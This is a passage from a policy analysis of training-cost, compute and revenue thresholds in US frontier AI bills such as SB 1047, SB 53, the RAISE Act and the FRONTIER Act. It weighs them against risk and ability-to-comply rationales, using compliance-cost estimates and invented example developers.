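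General ability also predicts some specific abilities better than others. Epoch AI compared individual benchmarks with its index of overall capability and found a median correlation of 0.90, though for one benchmark the correlation was only 0.46. The true figures are probably somewhat lower, because the index includes those benchmarks. So a generally capable model will usually be good at a given subject, but a regulator worried about biological weapons would learn more from testing the model on biology. A small model trained on specialised data could do badly on most benchmarks and still be dangerous in its own field. Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little computing power could present significant risks, and leave part of that problem to other laws.

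More capable models don't increase every kind of risk. They make fewer mistakes and may resist manipulation better, but people also rely on them for more important work. Heim and Koessler say nobody has the data to tell which effect is larger.

### Crude measures for light duties

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) defends cost and compute thresholds on the ground that a poor measure can still be good enough if its mistakes have minor consequences. It distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation.

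For substantive rules, the government needs to weigh costs and benefits carefully and use criteria it can change as it learns. Casper and colleagues add that cost and compute may be the only workable measures even for these rules until governments can evaluate AI systems well. They think such thresholds are easy to justify for process rules. If a law makes developers register any system that exceeds a cost or compute threshold, the government gets a much better view of the most advanced models. At worst, some companies do paperwork that the law wasn't meant to require of them, a burden Casper and colleagues consider negligible next to the risks.

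Not knowing which models are dangerous is usually an objection, but this argument makes it a reason to collect information. The argument works well for registration, which could take a few hours, but less well for the full range of what Casper and colleagues count as process regulation. Their list includes independent risk assessments, and mistakenly requiring a small company to hire outside assessors would cost it far more than mistakenly requiring it to fill out a form. They reply that the leading developers have already promised to do the more burdensome things on the list, but this doesn't help a company that hasn't.

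They also consider only the problem of covering too many models. A registration rule that misses a $6 million distilled model doesn't harm the developer, but it leaves a gap in the register, and a regulator may assume there is nothing there to examine. Registration is cheap, which is a reason to set the threshold low, and it would have to be much lower than $100 million to include distillers. Since they defend cost and compute thresholds together, their argument gives no reason to prefer dollars to operations.

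Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends compute thresholds partly because computing is so closely tied to cost that testing falls only on developers who can pay for it. Heim and Koessler list the same advantage. This may well be a good reason to use a FLOP count, but it concerns developers' capacity to comply and doesn't make the count a better sign of danger.

### What dollars add to a FLOP count

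If a regulator already knows how many operations went into a model, learning the cost of the run would improve its estimate of the danger only if money affected danger in some way other than by buying operations. For a given number of operations, differences in cost mostly reflect rental prices and how busy the developer kept its chips. A lower cost may even indicate more danger, because skilled engineers get higher utilisation and probably train better models too. At $1.70 per chip-hour, a lab with 50% utilisation would pay $96 million for 10^26 operations, while a lab with 25% would pay $191 million. A law that covered only models meeting both the FLOP threshold and a $100 million cost threshold would exempt the more competent lab if it calculated cost from the developer's actual chip-hours.

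Reasoning training is a real exception. During this stage chips spend much of their time generating answers, which uses them less efficiently, and Denain and Wu assume much lower utilisation for it than for the main run. At 10%, an operation costs four times as much as it does at 40%. Compare two models with 10^26 operations each, at $2.74 an hour:

- The developer uses every operation for the main run, at 40% utilisation. The total is $192 million.
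- The developer uses 80% of the operations for the main run and 20% for reasoning training, at 10% utilisation. The total is $308 million.

These models have the same FLOP count, but the $308 million model is probably more capable, as its higher cost suggests. This is partly luck, because the extra cost comes from idle chips and nobody has shown that it matches the extra capability. If engineers learn to keep chips busier during reasoning training, an equally capable model will cost less to train.

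The strongest argument for dollar thresholds is that they can count spending outside the final training run. *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most recent gains in efficiency may have come from better data, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on it. Developers also pay for experiments, for generating artificial training data and for reward models, which grade a model's answers during training. If two labs each use 10^26 operations in the final run, and one has spent $20 million on data and experiments while the other has spent $2 billion, the second probably has the better model. This difference shows up in total spending but not in the operation count. Ball and Ramakrishnan extend this reasoning to everything a company does.

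Training cost lacks this advantage because it covers only the final run, but the FRONTIER Act's broader measure keeps it. However, a follower may reach the same ability with less total spending, because it can learn from what the leaders found and skip most of the experiments. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern and found it at MiniMax but not at Z.ai, so the evidence from their three companies is thin. The distillation and efficiency figures are stronger evidence for it.

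High spending is thus some evidence that a model is dangerous, but low spending is poor evidence of safety. A drafter who wants to use dollars as a sign of danger should therefore make the law apply when either the dollar threshold or the FLOP threshold is met. The American laws and bills require both.

A regulator can also use a developer's spending to check its FLOP count. Denain and Wu took the spending of MiniMax and Z.ai from stock-market filings, but the operations used for some of the models had to be estimated. A regulator can run the cost formula backwards to find the most operations a budget could have bought. At $1.70 an hour and 40% utilisation, $20 million pays for at most 1.7 × 10^25 operations, so a developer with no other computing could not have trained a 10^26 model. If a developer reports 5 × 10^25 operations and $1 billion in computing costs, there may be an innocent explanation,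 such as many customers or failed experiments, but a regulator would have good reason to ask for it.

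## How well spending indicates ability to comply

Under SB 53, a developer with ten employees would need much the same safety plan as one with ten thousand. Each would have to read the statute, write the plan, set up a way to report incidents and, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* points out, review the plan every year. Much of this is a fixed cost that hardly grows with the size of the company, so it takes a bigger share of a small budget. The economic reason for sparing small developers is that a rule with little effect on a large lab could hold back its smaller competitors.

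The share is simple to calculate:

burden = yearly compliance cost ÷ yearly budget

A compliance cost of $1 million would be 20% of a $5 million budget, 1% of a $100 million budget and 0.1% of a $1 billion budget. But it is hard to find out what compliance costs.

### Published estimates of the cost

A detailed estimate for large models comes from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The Future Society is a non-profit that wanted stricter rules than the negotiators were considering. It priced the most demanding draft then on the table, an article written by the European Parliament, and arrived at three costs for each model:

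- Internal testing costs €362,500 for a model trained with 10^24 operations and €644,000 for one trained with 10^26. This pays for five extra staff at San Francisco salaries, for three months and just over five months respectively.
- Outside evaluation costs €101,000 for the smaller model and €410,000 for the larger. These figures come from conversations with experts and from prices in other regulated industries.
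- Documentation and a quality-management system cost €360,000 for either.

The total compliance cost is €0.8 million for the smaller model and €1.4 million for the larger, or about $0.9 million and $1.5 million at the exchange rate of the time. The Future Society estimated that the larger model needs 33 times as much investment as the smaller, but its compliance cost is only 1.7 times as high.

According to the memo, compliance costs between 0.07% and 1.34% of the investment in a model. The lower figure understates the relative cost for developers that rent chips, because it assumes that the developer buys all its chips, which brings the investment in a 10^26 model to nearly €2 billion. A developer that rented the chips for $192 million, as in the earlier example, would spend about another 0.8% on compliance. This is more than ten times the memo's lower figure, but still a small addition.

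In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several AI chatbots to read the RAISE Act bill and guess how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Rinehart, a critic of regulation who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, described the first-year work as roughly one full-time job. The bill as he described it still included regular outside audits, and staff hours would not include an auditor's fee.

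Rinehart's earlier article, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), gives hourly rates. California's economists used a blended wage of $56.40 for clerks, compliance officers and lawyers to estimate the cost of a privacy rule. Rinehart found market rates of $148 for cybersecurity consultants and $395 for some software engineers. First-year costs range from $60,000, for the fewest hours at the lowest rate, to $1.1 million, for the most hours at the highest rate.

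Neither method is good. In the same article, Rinehart used the chatbots to estimate the hours needed to comply with a rule on reporting about advanced models, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in 2024. ChatGPT estimated 280 hours for the first year and Claude estimated 1,140. The bureau's own figure was 5,000 hours a year for all companies together. Rinehart divided this by 15, the most companies the bureau expected to cover, and got 333 hours each. Dividing by five companies would have given 1,000. Rinehart, who calls all the estimates "heroic", took the higher chatbot answers as a sign that officials underestimate costs, but nobody had measured the cost of any of these rules, so the chatbots could equally have been too high.

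People also quote much higher percentages. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that complying with the EU AI Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total cost, and another that it could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. Neither estimate is for frontier models. €400,000 would be about 17% of a €2.4 million budget but 0.2% of a €200 million one, so a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the system's budget.

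The table applies the estimates for large models to three developers. The Future Society's rows assume one new model a year.

| Estimate | Yearly cost | $5 million budget | $100 million budget | $1 billion budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rinehart, fewest hours at $56.40 | $60,000 | 1.2% | 0.06% | 0.006% |
| The Future Society, 10^24 model | $0.9 million | 18% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| Rinehart, most hours at $395 | $1.1 million | 22% | 1.1% | 0.11% |
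| The Future Society, 10^26 model | $1.5 million | 30% | 1.5% | 0.15% |

The estimates differ by a factor of 25, but the developer with $100 million could afford even the highest, which is 1.5% of its budget. The difference matters much more for the developer with $5 million, which could absorb a cost of 1.2% of its budget without much trouble but might go out of business if the cost were 30%.

A drafter can also use the formula to set the threshold, by dividing the yearly cost of compliance by the largest share of a budget that seems bearable. If 2% is bearable, a cost of $1.5 million gives a threshold of $75 million, and a cost of $60,000 gives $3 million. Adding a $5 million yearly audit to the $1.5 million would raise the threshold to $325 million. The 2% is a political judgment, but the calculation at least ties the threshold to the duties, which the drafters in California and New York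 did not do when they cut duties and kept or raised their thresholds.

The $5 million audit price is invented. The outside audits in Illinois's law and the FRONTIER Act could be the largest compliance cost, exceeding the evaluations that The Future Society priced. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a shortage of people with the right mix of skills and warns that auditors may turn down the riskiest systems for fear of being sued. Both problems would tend to raise audit fees. New York will also charge developers fees to fund its new oversight office, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. These fees would be another fixed cost if every developer paid the same amount, but not if they were proportional to revenue.

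### Money spent and money left

The budget in the formula is money a developer can still decide how to use, while training cost measures money, or computing, that it has already used. If a startup raises $120 million and spends $105 million of it on one training run, a compliance bill of $1.1 million is about 1% of what it spent and 7% of the $15 million it has left.

If the law is already in force, the startup can anticipate the cost of complying and reserve the money before the training run begins. Duties that last for years are harder to plan for, because under the first RAISE Act the startup would still have had them even if its model failed and its investors lost interest.

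A startup may also have plenty of money and few people. Guido Appenzeller, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), describes such companies in *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, a recorded conversation with Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy. A typical one might have seven employees, most with doctorates in computer science and none with a background in law, and spend much of its investors' money on computing. If each employee works 2,000 hours a year, the compliance work in Rinehart's highest estimate would take 20% of the company's working time. Hiring outsiders to do it would cost about 1% of a $100 million budget, so the company can afford to comply. But finding and supervising them would delay the company while it competes with labs that already have a legal department. This delay is Appenzeller's main complaint, and the burden formula leaves it out.

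A developer may have a high training cost without ever having had that much money. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act required developers to value computing at market cloud prices. This is sensible for estimating the size of a run, since it stops a company from making a large run look small by using a low internal rate. But the rule also assigns a cost to donated computing, which makes it the wrong way to estimate a developer's means. A non-profit that received 40 million free chip-hours would have a training cost of $110 million at $2.74 an hour, even if it had only $2 million in the bank.

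The opposite mistake, underestimating a company's means, is more common. A low training cost shows little about means because rich companies often train cheap models. Denain and Wu's figures imply that OpenAI put less than a tenth of its research computing into final runs. Judged by training cost, a company with billions in the bank that trains only $30 million models would look poorer than the startup with $15 million left.

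### The Andreessen Horowitz case for a revenue test

Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047 and has since made the fullest argument against training-cost thresholds as a way to protect startups, in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025). Appenzeller and Perault begin by contrasting AI models with buildings. They argue that an expensive building almost certainly has a big developer behind it and that it is easy to work out who paid for what, but that neither is true of AI models.

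Several developers may contribute to one model. If a startup spends $10 million fine-tuning an open model that another developer spent $40 million training, the law has to specify whether the startup's model cost $10 million or $50 million. The startup may not be able to find out the $40 million figure, because open models often come without a record of what their training cost.

Appenzeller and Perault describe a small model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on worked examples of reasoning. They think the final run cost less than $1,000. The research behind the examples very likely cost millions, and all the related research at both companies might come to about $1 billion. These are guesses, but they show that the cost of the same model can vary enormously depending on which expenses a statute counts.

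They also argue that small companies do spend $100 million, because training is expensive and investors give them large sums to do it. Treating them as big companies because of that spending would put them further behind. A company with substantial revenue already has a product on the market and can pay for lawyers and audits. They therefore prefer a revenue threshold, though they concede that a low one, such as the $5 million in a Colorado proposal, would catch many startups.

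The firm has a financial interest in this argument. In a letter to Senator Wiener about SB 1047, a16z (2024) reported that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI developers. A revenue test exempts a company while it depends on investors' money, which is when a venture capital firm is most exposed. The firm would also prefer rules only on harmful uses of AI, with none on its development. Perault recounts that readers asked why anyone would exempt companies from a bad law instead of passing a good one, and he agreed with them.

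None of that makes the argument wrong, and the firm's partners sit on the boards of such companies. But some of their evidence undercuts the claim that a $100 million threshold catches startups. The 2024 letter says that the training costs of even early-stage startups "routinely exceed this threshold", but supports this only by saying that many startups had raised more than $100 million, which is different from spending that much on computing for a single model. The same letter names only three models, from Google, Meta and OpenAI, that had passed or probably passed 3 × 10^25 operations, which is less than a third of SB 1047's computing threshold.

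Appenzeller and Perault also estimate that as much as 90% of the cost of developing a model comes before the final run, and argue that a startup's total costs can therefore easily pass $100 million. But SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act counted only the cost of computing for the final run. If the 90% figure is right, a developer with a $100 million final run may have spent $1 billion altogether, and would probably not be considered small. The argument is stronger against a measure of total spending, such as the FRONTIER Act's, although that bill sets its lower spending threshold at $1 billion and adds a revenue test.

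In the recorded conversation, Appenzeller calls any computing threshold "a time bomb" because chips improve so quickly that a hobbyist will eventually be able to pass it. This is a fair criticism of a FLOP threshold used alone to spare small developers. With a cost floor, cheaper chips instead let a startup train a bigger model before it has any legal duties. As a sign of ability to comply, the floor holds up about as well over time as a revenue figure, since inflation slowly erodes both.

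Revenue is also a flawed measure of a developer's resources. Besides missing pre-revenue labs, it can miss developers that do not prioritise releasing products. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives Safe Superintelligence as an example. Deciding how high to set the threshold is another problem. Appenzeller and Perault mention a Texas proposal that set it at $100 billion in revenue, which they think would probably still separate startups from larger companies. That threshold would have exempted OpenAI and Anthropic when they wrote.

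They also worry about the opposite error. Appenzeller describes a company with only tens of employees that reached an annual run rate of $500 million after about 15 months of sales, and Perault objects that SB 53 would put it in the same category as Google. Run rate is the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve. If the company's sales grew steadily from zero, it had taken in only about $310 million by then, spread over at least two calendar years, so it had not yet met SB 53's revenue test. To fall in the same category as Google, it would also need to have trained a frontier model. Even at the highest estimate in the table, a company with $500 million in sales would spend 0.3% of them on compliance. Perault accepts that a legislator could fairly expect a company the size of Appenzeller's example to have a lawyer on staff.

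### The reply that $100 million is not small

When SB 1047's drafters added the cost floor, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that it was nonsense for anyone spending over $100 million on computing to claim to be a "little guy" who could not comply. He thought the floor resolved the concern about compliance for academics and small businesses, because the law would not apply to them.

The table supports him on a safety plan and ordinary testing, and so do figures on how developers divide their spending. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that hardware makes up roughly half to two-thirds of the cost of developing a frontier model, and research staff a quarter to half. At those proportions, a developer with $100 million of hardware costs has total costs of $150 million to $200 million, including at least $38 million for research staff, and so employs many more than seven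 people. The proportions describe established labs, so Appenzeller's startup could still exist, but it would be unusual.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a much lower sum. It proposes covering some fine-tuned models when the fine-tuning takes more than 15% of the computing used to train the original. If the original cost $100 million, this means spending over $15 million, which the paper argues only large organisations could sustain. The inference is weaker here because venture capital firms invest $15 million in very small companies. And if the original cost $20 million, the threshold would be only $3 million, and compliance could take up to half of that budget.

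Mowshowitz also thought that the developers exempted by the floor would have paid little to comply without it. SB 1047 already gave a "limited duty exemption" to a developer that could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had hazardous capabilities or might come close to having them. The amendments that added the floor relaxed this standard to "reasonable assurance". He expected that by 2026 somebody else would already have trained a larger model than $100 million could buy, and a developer could claim the exemption by showing that its own model was no more capable than that one. The floor would then save the developer only a little paperwork. His argument assumes that the larger model had qualified for the exemption. If it hadn't, the smaller developer would have had to test its own model and defend the results, which is the expensive part of complying.

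His reply is therefore strong when a developer paid for its own computing and has to write a plan, file a few reports and run some tests. It is weaker when the computing was donated. If the developer must have continuous outside verification, nobody can judge the reply until verifiers publish their prices.

### Growth near the threshold

*More on SB 53* summarises a different complaint, which economists make about any exemption based on size. If two companies do the same thing and only one bears the cost of regulation, the exempt company gains an advantage it hasn't earned by being better. Companies may also stop growing just below the threshold. The standard example is France, where employers take on extra legal duties at fifty employees, so a firm with 49 has a reason not to hire. If challengers stay small to remain exempt, the exemption ends up protecting the largest companies from competition.

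How much this matters for AI depends on what a developer loses by staying below the threshold. Suppose a lab keeps 10 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales, and becoming a large frontier developer costs it $1.5 million a year. Growing from $499 million in sales to $510 million would lower its profit, but growing to $520 million would raise it. A lab that expects to reach $900 million will not stay below the threshold to save $1.5 million. The French problem is worse because a shop or a small factory can remain at 49 employees for decades, while a frontier lab that stops growing usually falls behind.

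A training-cost threshold is much easier to avoid. A lab planning a $102 million run could cut its computing by 3% and train almost the same model for $99 million. Under SB 1047, it would have avoided every duty tied to that model. Drafters should expect training costs to cluster just below any such threshold.

Large companies can also pay exempt ones to do the regulated work. SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates but not of customers, so a company with $50 billion in revenue could commission a frontier model from an independent lab with $20 million. The lab would then be the frontier developer and have only the lighter duties. Appenzeller expects large companies to do most of this gaming, for example by having a foreign firm train a model and release it back to them as open source.

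Removing the exemption would still leave a distortion, because legislators have to choose between a fixed cost that burdens every small developer and a sudden increase in cost at some size. *More on SB 53* accepts a practical case for exempting smaller firms, because compliance programmes are expensive and can protect established companies from new ones. Legislators can make each increase smaller by using several tiers, as SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do, or by reducing what smaller developers pay to meet the same duty, for instance through a public subsidy for their first audit.

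### University labs

A university lab differs from a startup in ways that affect all of these measures. It has no sales or investors, its computing often comes from a grant or donation, and it belongs to an institution that may be very rich.

For now, universities are far below all of the thresholds. In January 2024 the University of Texas at Austin announced a cluster of 600 H100 chips, then among the largest at any university. Running all of them nonstop for a year gives 5.3 million chip-hours, worth about $14 million at $2.74 each. A run of 10^26 operations takes 70 million chip-hours, so the whole cluster would have to work on one model for more than 13 years. The FLOP threshold already exempts a lab like this, so a $100 million cost floor makes no difference to it.

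Public computing could make spending a less reliable sign of ability to comply. SB 53 created a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cluster that the University of California might host. Private donations could help pay for it, according to a California Legislature staff analysis. If such a cluster gave one professor enough computing time to train a frontier model, the professor's lab would have a training cost of well over $100 million under a rule based on market cloud prices, even though it had paid nothing.

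A revenue test, which Andreessen Horowitz prefers for startups, would be the worst of the dollar tests for university researchers like the professor. Large research universities take in billions of dollars a year from tuition, grants and hospitals, and SB 53 would count all of it. On a plain reading, a private university with $2 billion in revenue that trained one frontier model would be a large frontier developer, with the full set of duties, while a startup with the same model and $300 million in sales would not.

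Whether the university could afford the duties depends on whose budget counts. A cost of $1.5 million is 30% of a professor's $5 million grant but less than 0.1% of the university's revenue. The law would place the duty on the university, but the university might well make the lab pay. Universities already employ lawyers and safety committees, so they have paid part of the fixed cost of complying. They are less likely to have staff who can test whether a model can help with biological weapons and report the results to a regulator.

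Legislators could instead exempt universities by name, as New York's did in 2025 for accredited colleges and universities doing academic research (DLA Piper, 2025). A named exemption doesn't depend on the price of chips or on who paid for them, so it would protect the professor with donated computing. But it also creates arguments about which institutions and projects qualify. A non-profit research institute that awards no degrees would not be exempt, though it may have less money than any large university. A project that a company pays for and a professor leads might or might not count as academic research. If it did, the company could supply the chips, let the university train the model and use the published result, without either of them having to write a safety plan.

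A training-cost threshold protects today's university labs as well as an explicit academic exemption does, and it avoids disputes over what counts as academic. The exemption becomes useful once public clusters can support frontier training, or if a law uses a revenue threshold. A drafter who copies California's $500 million revenue threshold and wants to spare universities should therefore add an academic exemption. It could cover only the most expensive duties, such as audits, so that universities would still have to report accidents.

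## Where the two purposes give different answers

A threshold that sounds reasonable can still give a strange result for a particular developer. It helps to run a few invented developers through several texts and compare the results:

- An established lab trained a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, in a run worth $400 million. It has $10 billion a year in revenue from AI and has spent $15 billion on AI in three years.
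- A pre-revenue lab trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, in a run worth $200 million. It has spent $4 billion in three years, $1.5 billion of that in the last year, all of it on AI research.
- A university group trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations on a public computing cluster. Renting the same computing would have cost $120 million. The group belongs to a private university with $2 billion in yearly revenue.
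- An independent distiller spent $6 million and used 10^24 operations to train a small model on a stronger model's outputs. The small model is nearly as capable as the leading ones.
- A retailer with $50 billion in yearly revenue trained a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, in a run worth $90 million. It had never trained one before, and the result is mediocre. It has spent $300 million on AI in three years.

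The price per operation varies because the developers trained at different times. In the table, "full" means all the duties a text places on a developer of that kind, and "light" means only the duties of the lowest tier.

| Developer | Risk rationale | Capacity rationale | SB 1047 | RAISE Act (2025) | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's June 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established lab | Cover | Cover | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |
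| Pre-revenue lab | Cover | Cover | Full | Full | Light | Light | Full |
| University group | Cover | Exempt | Full | None | Full | Light | None |
| Independent distiller | Cover | Exempt | None | None | None | None | None |
| Retailer | Exempt | Cover | None | None | Full | Light | None |

All five texts cover the established lab and exempt the distiller, but they disagree about the other three developers.

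The RAISE Act as first passed and Anthropic's plan give the same answers in every row. A drafter would get those answers by imposing duties on dangerous developers and excusing any that could not afford to comply, since only the two labs are both dangerous and rich. But the match is partly luck, as the RAISE Act would have missed the retailer only because chips were cheap when the company trained its model, and Anthropic's plan would drop the pre-revenue lab if it cut its spending to $900 million a year. Five invented developers are too few to rank the texts, though they are enough to expose a problem in one.

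### The university group and the retailer

SB 1047's drafters added the $100 million floor to spare developers with limited means. In the table it does the opposite, since the university group has every duty in the bill and the retailer, by far the richest of the five, has none.

The retailer's run fell below SB 1047's cost floor because the retailer trained when lower chip prices made computing about 18% cheaper than it was for the university's run. The university's run was worth $100 million for each 10^26 operations. At that price, the retailer's run would have cost $110 million, and SB 1047 would have covered it.

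SB 53 gives the established lab and the retailer the full duties because it counts all of a developer's revenue. The pre-revenue lab gets only the light duties, although it used more computing power than either of them and has billions to spend. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025), a Lawfare article, treats revenue as a sign of risk. That is right for the established lab, but the law is wrong to put heavier duties on the retailer than on the pre-revenue lab.

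There is still a respectable argument for covering the retailer. Its model is assumed in the table to be mediocre, but a regulator wouldn't know that until somebody had tested it, and the retailer can easily pay for the tests. If lawmakers don't know which models above 10^26 operations are dangerous, they can reasonably ask the developers who can afford it to find out. This justifies one serious assessment of the model, but it is a weaker reason for a permanent compliance programme once the assessment has shown that the model can't do much harm.

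The FRONTIER Act puts the university group and the retailer in its lowest tier, but only because they spend little on AI. The university takes in $6 billion over the bill's 36-month period, which is more than the $5 billion the highest tier requires. The spending test also treats the university's free computing more sensibly than SB 1047 did. It counts amounts "paid or incurred", which probably excludes free computing, whereas SB 1047 would have valued it at market prices.

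Anthropic's plan exempts the retailer because the plan counts only "AI-derived" revenue, but it doesn't explain what that term means for a company that sells groceries. If the retailer's model recommends products to shoppers, some sales come from those recommendations. The threshold is $500 million, which is 1% of the retailer's revenue, so an agency that counted those sales could subject the retailer to every duty without any change to the rule's text. A drafter who copies the term should say whether it covers only revenue from selling AI or also revenue from selling other things with AI's help.

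### The independent distiller

The two rationales conflict most clearly in the case of the distiller. Its model could do nearly as much harm as the established lab's, though the case is invented and real distillation may not preserve so much ability. Complying would cost the distiller a quarter of what it spent on the whole project, based on The Future Society's estimate that compliance costs $1.5 million for a large model.

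All five texts resolve the conflict by exempting the distiller. SB 1047, SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's plan exempt it because its training run is too small, so it would have no duties even if a legislature cut every dollar threshold to zero. Only the first RAISE Act had a separate route for covering distilled models, but the distiller was still exempt because it fell short of the Act's $100 million total for the developer.

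Even that route depended on how the distiller spent its money. At the pre-revenue lab's prices, 10^24 operations cost about $1 million. If the distiller spent the other $5 million on buying the stronger model's answers, its computing cost was far below the RAISE Act's $5 million floor, and its model didn't count as a frontier model. If it spent the money on chips that stood idle for much of the run, its computing cost might have passed the floor, though the danger would be the same.

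The capacity rationale also doesn't justify exempting the distiller from duties that cost little to meet, such as reporting the theft of its model. The texts exempt it from those too because all their duties apply only to developers that meet the FLOP threshold.

The law could also give duties to the developer of the stronger model, which can usually bear them. Anthropic proposes that covered developers monitor for unauthorised distillation, and that the government create channels for them to report attempts to the responsible agency and to each other. This would put the cost on a rich company while dealing with a danger that a poor one creates. But while a lab can see suspicious traffic on its own service, if it has published the model's weights, anyone can distil the model on private computers without being noticed. The second half of Anthropic's plan aims to make biological and cyber attacks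 harder to carry out "wherever the capability originates", which doesn't depend on finding the distiller, but the company says that the most important of these defences take years to build.

### The pre-revenue lab and the "Ilya loophole"

Both rationales support covering the pre-revenue lab, because it has a powerful model and a lot of money. When a revenue test gives the lab only the light duties, the reason is that the test measures capacity badly, not that it strikes a compromise between risk and capacity.

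The closest real example is Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024. The company's joint announcement with the chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) describes it as having "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It doesn't intend to sell weaker models first. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, calls it a lab with no product, so it presumably had few or no sales when the article came out in July.

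SSI certainly had money. Nvidia agreed that month to invest $5 billion, a person briefed on the deal told Reuters reporter Seetharaman. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that SSI had raised $7 billion by late August and had a staff of more than 50, but did not make clear whether the total included Nvidia's money. The same article quoted an investor's prediction that a first model would appear within days, so these facts describe SSI only as it stood in August.

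SSI can afford a safety plan. A compliance cost of $1.5 million is 0.03% of $5 billion. Staff time is tighter, but even the highest of Rinehart's chatbot estimates, 2,810 hours in the first year, would take less than 3% of the working time of 50 people. Andreessen Horowitz, which argued for revenue thresholds as a way to protect startups, has invested in SSI.

The risk side is harder to judge because SSI has not disclosed its training compute, which may never have passed 10^26 operations. SSI could afford to pass that level, since $5 billion would pay for 26 runs at the $192 million worked out earlier. NVIDIA also expects the deal to increase SSI's computing by an order of magnitude, which would take a lab that could manage 2 × 10^25 operations to 2 × 10^26. But *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026) explains that Sutskever believes the returns from scaling up today's language models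 are diminishing and wants a different method. If SSI finds one that needs far less computing, it could build something very capable without passing the FLOP threshold in any American law.

The gap in the revenue tests is nicknamed the "Ilya loophole". It was widest in the June 2026 discussion draft of the federal bill, which applied a $50 million revenue floor even to the lowest tier. The floor was based on revenue from the prior calendar year, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

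The FRONTIER Act closes part of the gap, since its lowest tier has no dollar test. But a pre-revenue lab can't reach a higher tier, because the text from the U.S. House of Representatives requires a large frontier developer to meet "both" the revenue test and the spending test. The top tier has the same two-part requirement. The invented lab would not qualify for either tier even if it had spent $40 billion instead of $4 billion.

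Affiliates' revenue or interest income could change this result. The bill counts affiliates' revenue, so a lab owned by a big company would usually meet the threshold. An affiliate must control the lab, be controlled by it or share a controller with it, and Nvidia's investment probably doesn't qualify. Chinese press coverage values SSI at about $32 billion, at which $5 billion would buy roughly 15% of the company. As for interest, a lab with $5 billion in the bank at 4% earns $200 million a year, and the bill does not define "gross revenues". Companies outside finance normally report interest separately from revenue, so it probably wouldn't count. Still, it would be odd if the main federal duties for a lab of this kind depended on how the bill treats bank interest, and defining the term would settle the question.

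In the lowest tier, the pre-revenue lab would have to publish a report when it deploys a frontier model. Giving the model to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. A lab that keeps its model to itself would therefore have one practical duty, to report critical safety incidents. The Secretary of Commerce would have little information on which to base an emergency order against it. Nvidia says it invested after getting "rare access" to SSI's research, which the light duties would not give any official.

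The best defence of the revenue condition is that revenue shows how many people can use a model, but this holds only for labs that sell access. A lab that keeps its weights private and has no sales has no customers who could misuse its model, so perhaps the heavier duties can wait until it starts selling. If the pre-revenue lab instead published its weights for free download, millions of people could use the model and nobody could take it back. The lab would still have no revenue, so it would stay in the lowest tier for as long as it went on giving its models away. The defence also leaves out what can go wrong before anyone outside the lab has access.

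Anthropic's plan avoids the problem by joining its revenue and spending tests with "or". It would cover the hypothetical lab, and it would cover SSI if SSI spent more than $1 billion a year on research and trained with more than 10^25 operations. Nvidia's $5 billion alone would put SSI above the spending threshold if SSI spent it evenly over four years, but not if it spent it evenly over six. A covered lab would have to publish a risk report every six months that included any internal model substantially riskier than its public ones. A lab with no public models would have to include any seriously risky model it had.

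### The same threshold three years later

The two rationales can justify the same figure today but different changes to it later. Suppose 10^26 operations cost $100 million, and legislators choose a $100 million training-cost threshold for both reasons. Computing then gets 30% cheaper every year while consumer prices rise by 3%.

On the risk rationale, the threshold should stay attached to the same amount of computing. After three years, the run costs:

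$100 million × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = $34.3 million

On the capacity rationale, the threshold should stay attached to the same amount of purchasing power, because $100 million buys fewer lawyers and engineers after three years of inflation. The equivalent sum is:

$100 million × 1.03 × 1.03 × 1.03 = $109.3 million

One figure should fall by two thirds and the other rise by 9%. The difference is larger if the risk rationale is based on a model's abilities rather than its computing. The third column below assumes that the computing developers need to reach the same ability halves each year, the slowest of the rates discussed earlier.

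| Years from now | Same computing | Same ability | Same purchasing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $70 million | $35 million | $103 million |
| 2 | $49 million | $12 million | $106 million |
| 3 | $34 million | $4.3 million | $109 million |

SB 1047 would have raised its cost floor with inflation. Under these assumptions, the floor three years later would exempt every run up to about 3.2 × 10^26 operations. A model like the pre-revenue lab's would then cost $69 million to train and would no longer be covered, although the lab might have as much money as before. Only the established lab would still be covered.

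Averaging the two figures doesn't help much. The average of $34 million and $109 million is about $72 million, which would exempt the $69 million run and cover one that used 10% more computing. Neither rationale justifies treating those two developers differently. A drafter who wants one figure to serve both purposes has to decide which purpose will govern updates to it.

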